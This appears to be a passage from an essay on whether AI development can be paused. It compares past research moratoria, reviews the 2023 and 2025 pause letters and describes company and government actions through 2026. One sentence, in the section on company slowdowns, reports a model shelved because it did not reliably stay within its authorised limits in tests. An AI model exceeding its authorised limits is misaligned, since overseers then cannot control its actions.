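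| Research | Cost of holding back | Military value | Who could do it | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few months' delay | Not yet clear | A small number of laboratories | Fairly easy in a small field | The pause held |
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Disputed | Mainly states | Very hard | America stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
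| Human cloning | Low | None | Skilled fertility laboratories | Hard before a birth | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Low at first, now rising | None known | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | Three known children |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Very little | Very few laboratories | Fairly easy for now | Not yet tested |

AI is harder to give up or slow than any of these in that holding back would cost companies and countries enormous sums, and armies already want the technology. But only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres, which makes the research easier to restrict.

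### The letters asking for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes the letter's description of companies "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not agree.

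Kurzweil refused to sign. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he called the criterion "too vague to be practical" and warned that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He also mentioned AI's benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy, and thought people could deal with the safety concerns in a more tailored way. He had made largely the same objections to Joy in 2000. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the pause "a terrible idea", according to Fortune (2023). A spokesperson for Anthropic told the magazine that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

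Kurzweil was right about the criterion. "More powerful" had no unit, and OpenAI had not said how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. But governments soon found something they could measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union later set a threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a company can tell in advance whether it will cross the line. (President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.)

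He was also right that coordination would fail. The Guardian reported six months later that more than 30,000 people had signed but no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt "trapped" by competition. Executives have an obvious reason to tell a campaigner this, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

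In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. The ban would not cover useful, narrower AI, so Kurzweil's complaint about lost benefits applies less to it than to the 2023 letter, but his complaint about vagueness still applies. Nobody knows how to recognise in advance the training run that will produce a superintelligence, so a company could sincerely believe that the ban did not cover its next model.

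### When AI companies slowed down

AI companies did slow some of their work in 2026, though not in response to a letter. OpenAI paused some work after the July and September incidents, and also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

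These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, because the companies acted without a treaty while their rivals carried on. But each pause covered particular work and followed a specific failure, and the company could end it whenever it chose. It is much harder to stop indefinitely over a danger that has not yet appeared.

Anthropic's policy shows how competition weakens such promises. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Its new position is close to Vinge's argument, even though the company takes the danger seriously.

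On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

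Independent evaluators do not slow research by themselves, which may be why two rivals could accept them so quickly. They could still help with the trust dilemma, which depends on what each company believes about the others, because an evaluator who sees a company's work can tell outsiders whether it has really paused. The other two proposals require rivals to act together.

Some people suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that some executives warning about AI stood to profit from rules that would create a cartel of approved suppliers. A slowdown that applied only to newcomers would deserve this suspicion, but one that held back the leaders would mostly help their trailing competitors.

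### The American government's position

In 2023 the campaigners hoped governments would act if companies did not. But in September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

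Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. Neither is an agreement to slow down, but each government could use them to learn what the other intends. That matters because one of the main reasons for racing is the belief that the rival will never stop. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

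If governments ever agreed to limit the computing power used for AI, inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use, which is far easier than finding a hidden biology laboratory. But if the efficiency of AI algorithms keeps tripling every year, as it roughly has in the past, in three years a company could do within the same limit what would now take 27 times as much computing power. Governments would have to lower the limit every year to keep the most capable models from improving. Eventually a small data centre could train a dangerous model, and inspectors would face the problem that Joy raised about biology.
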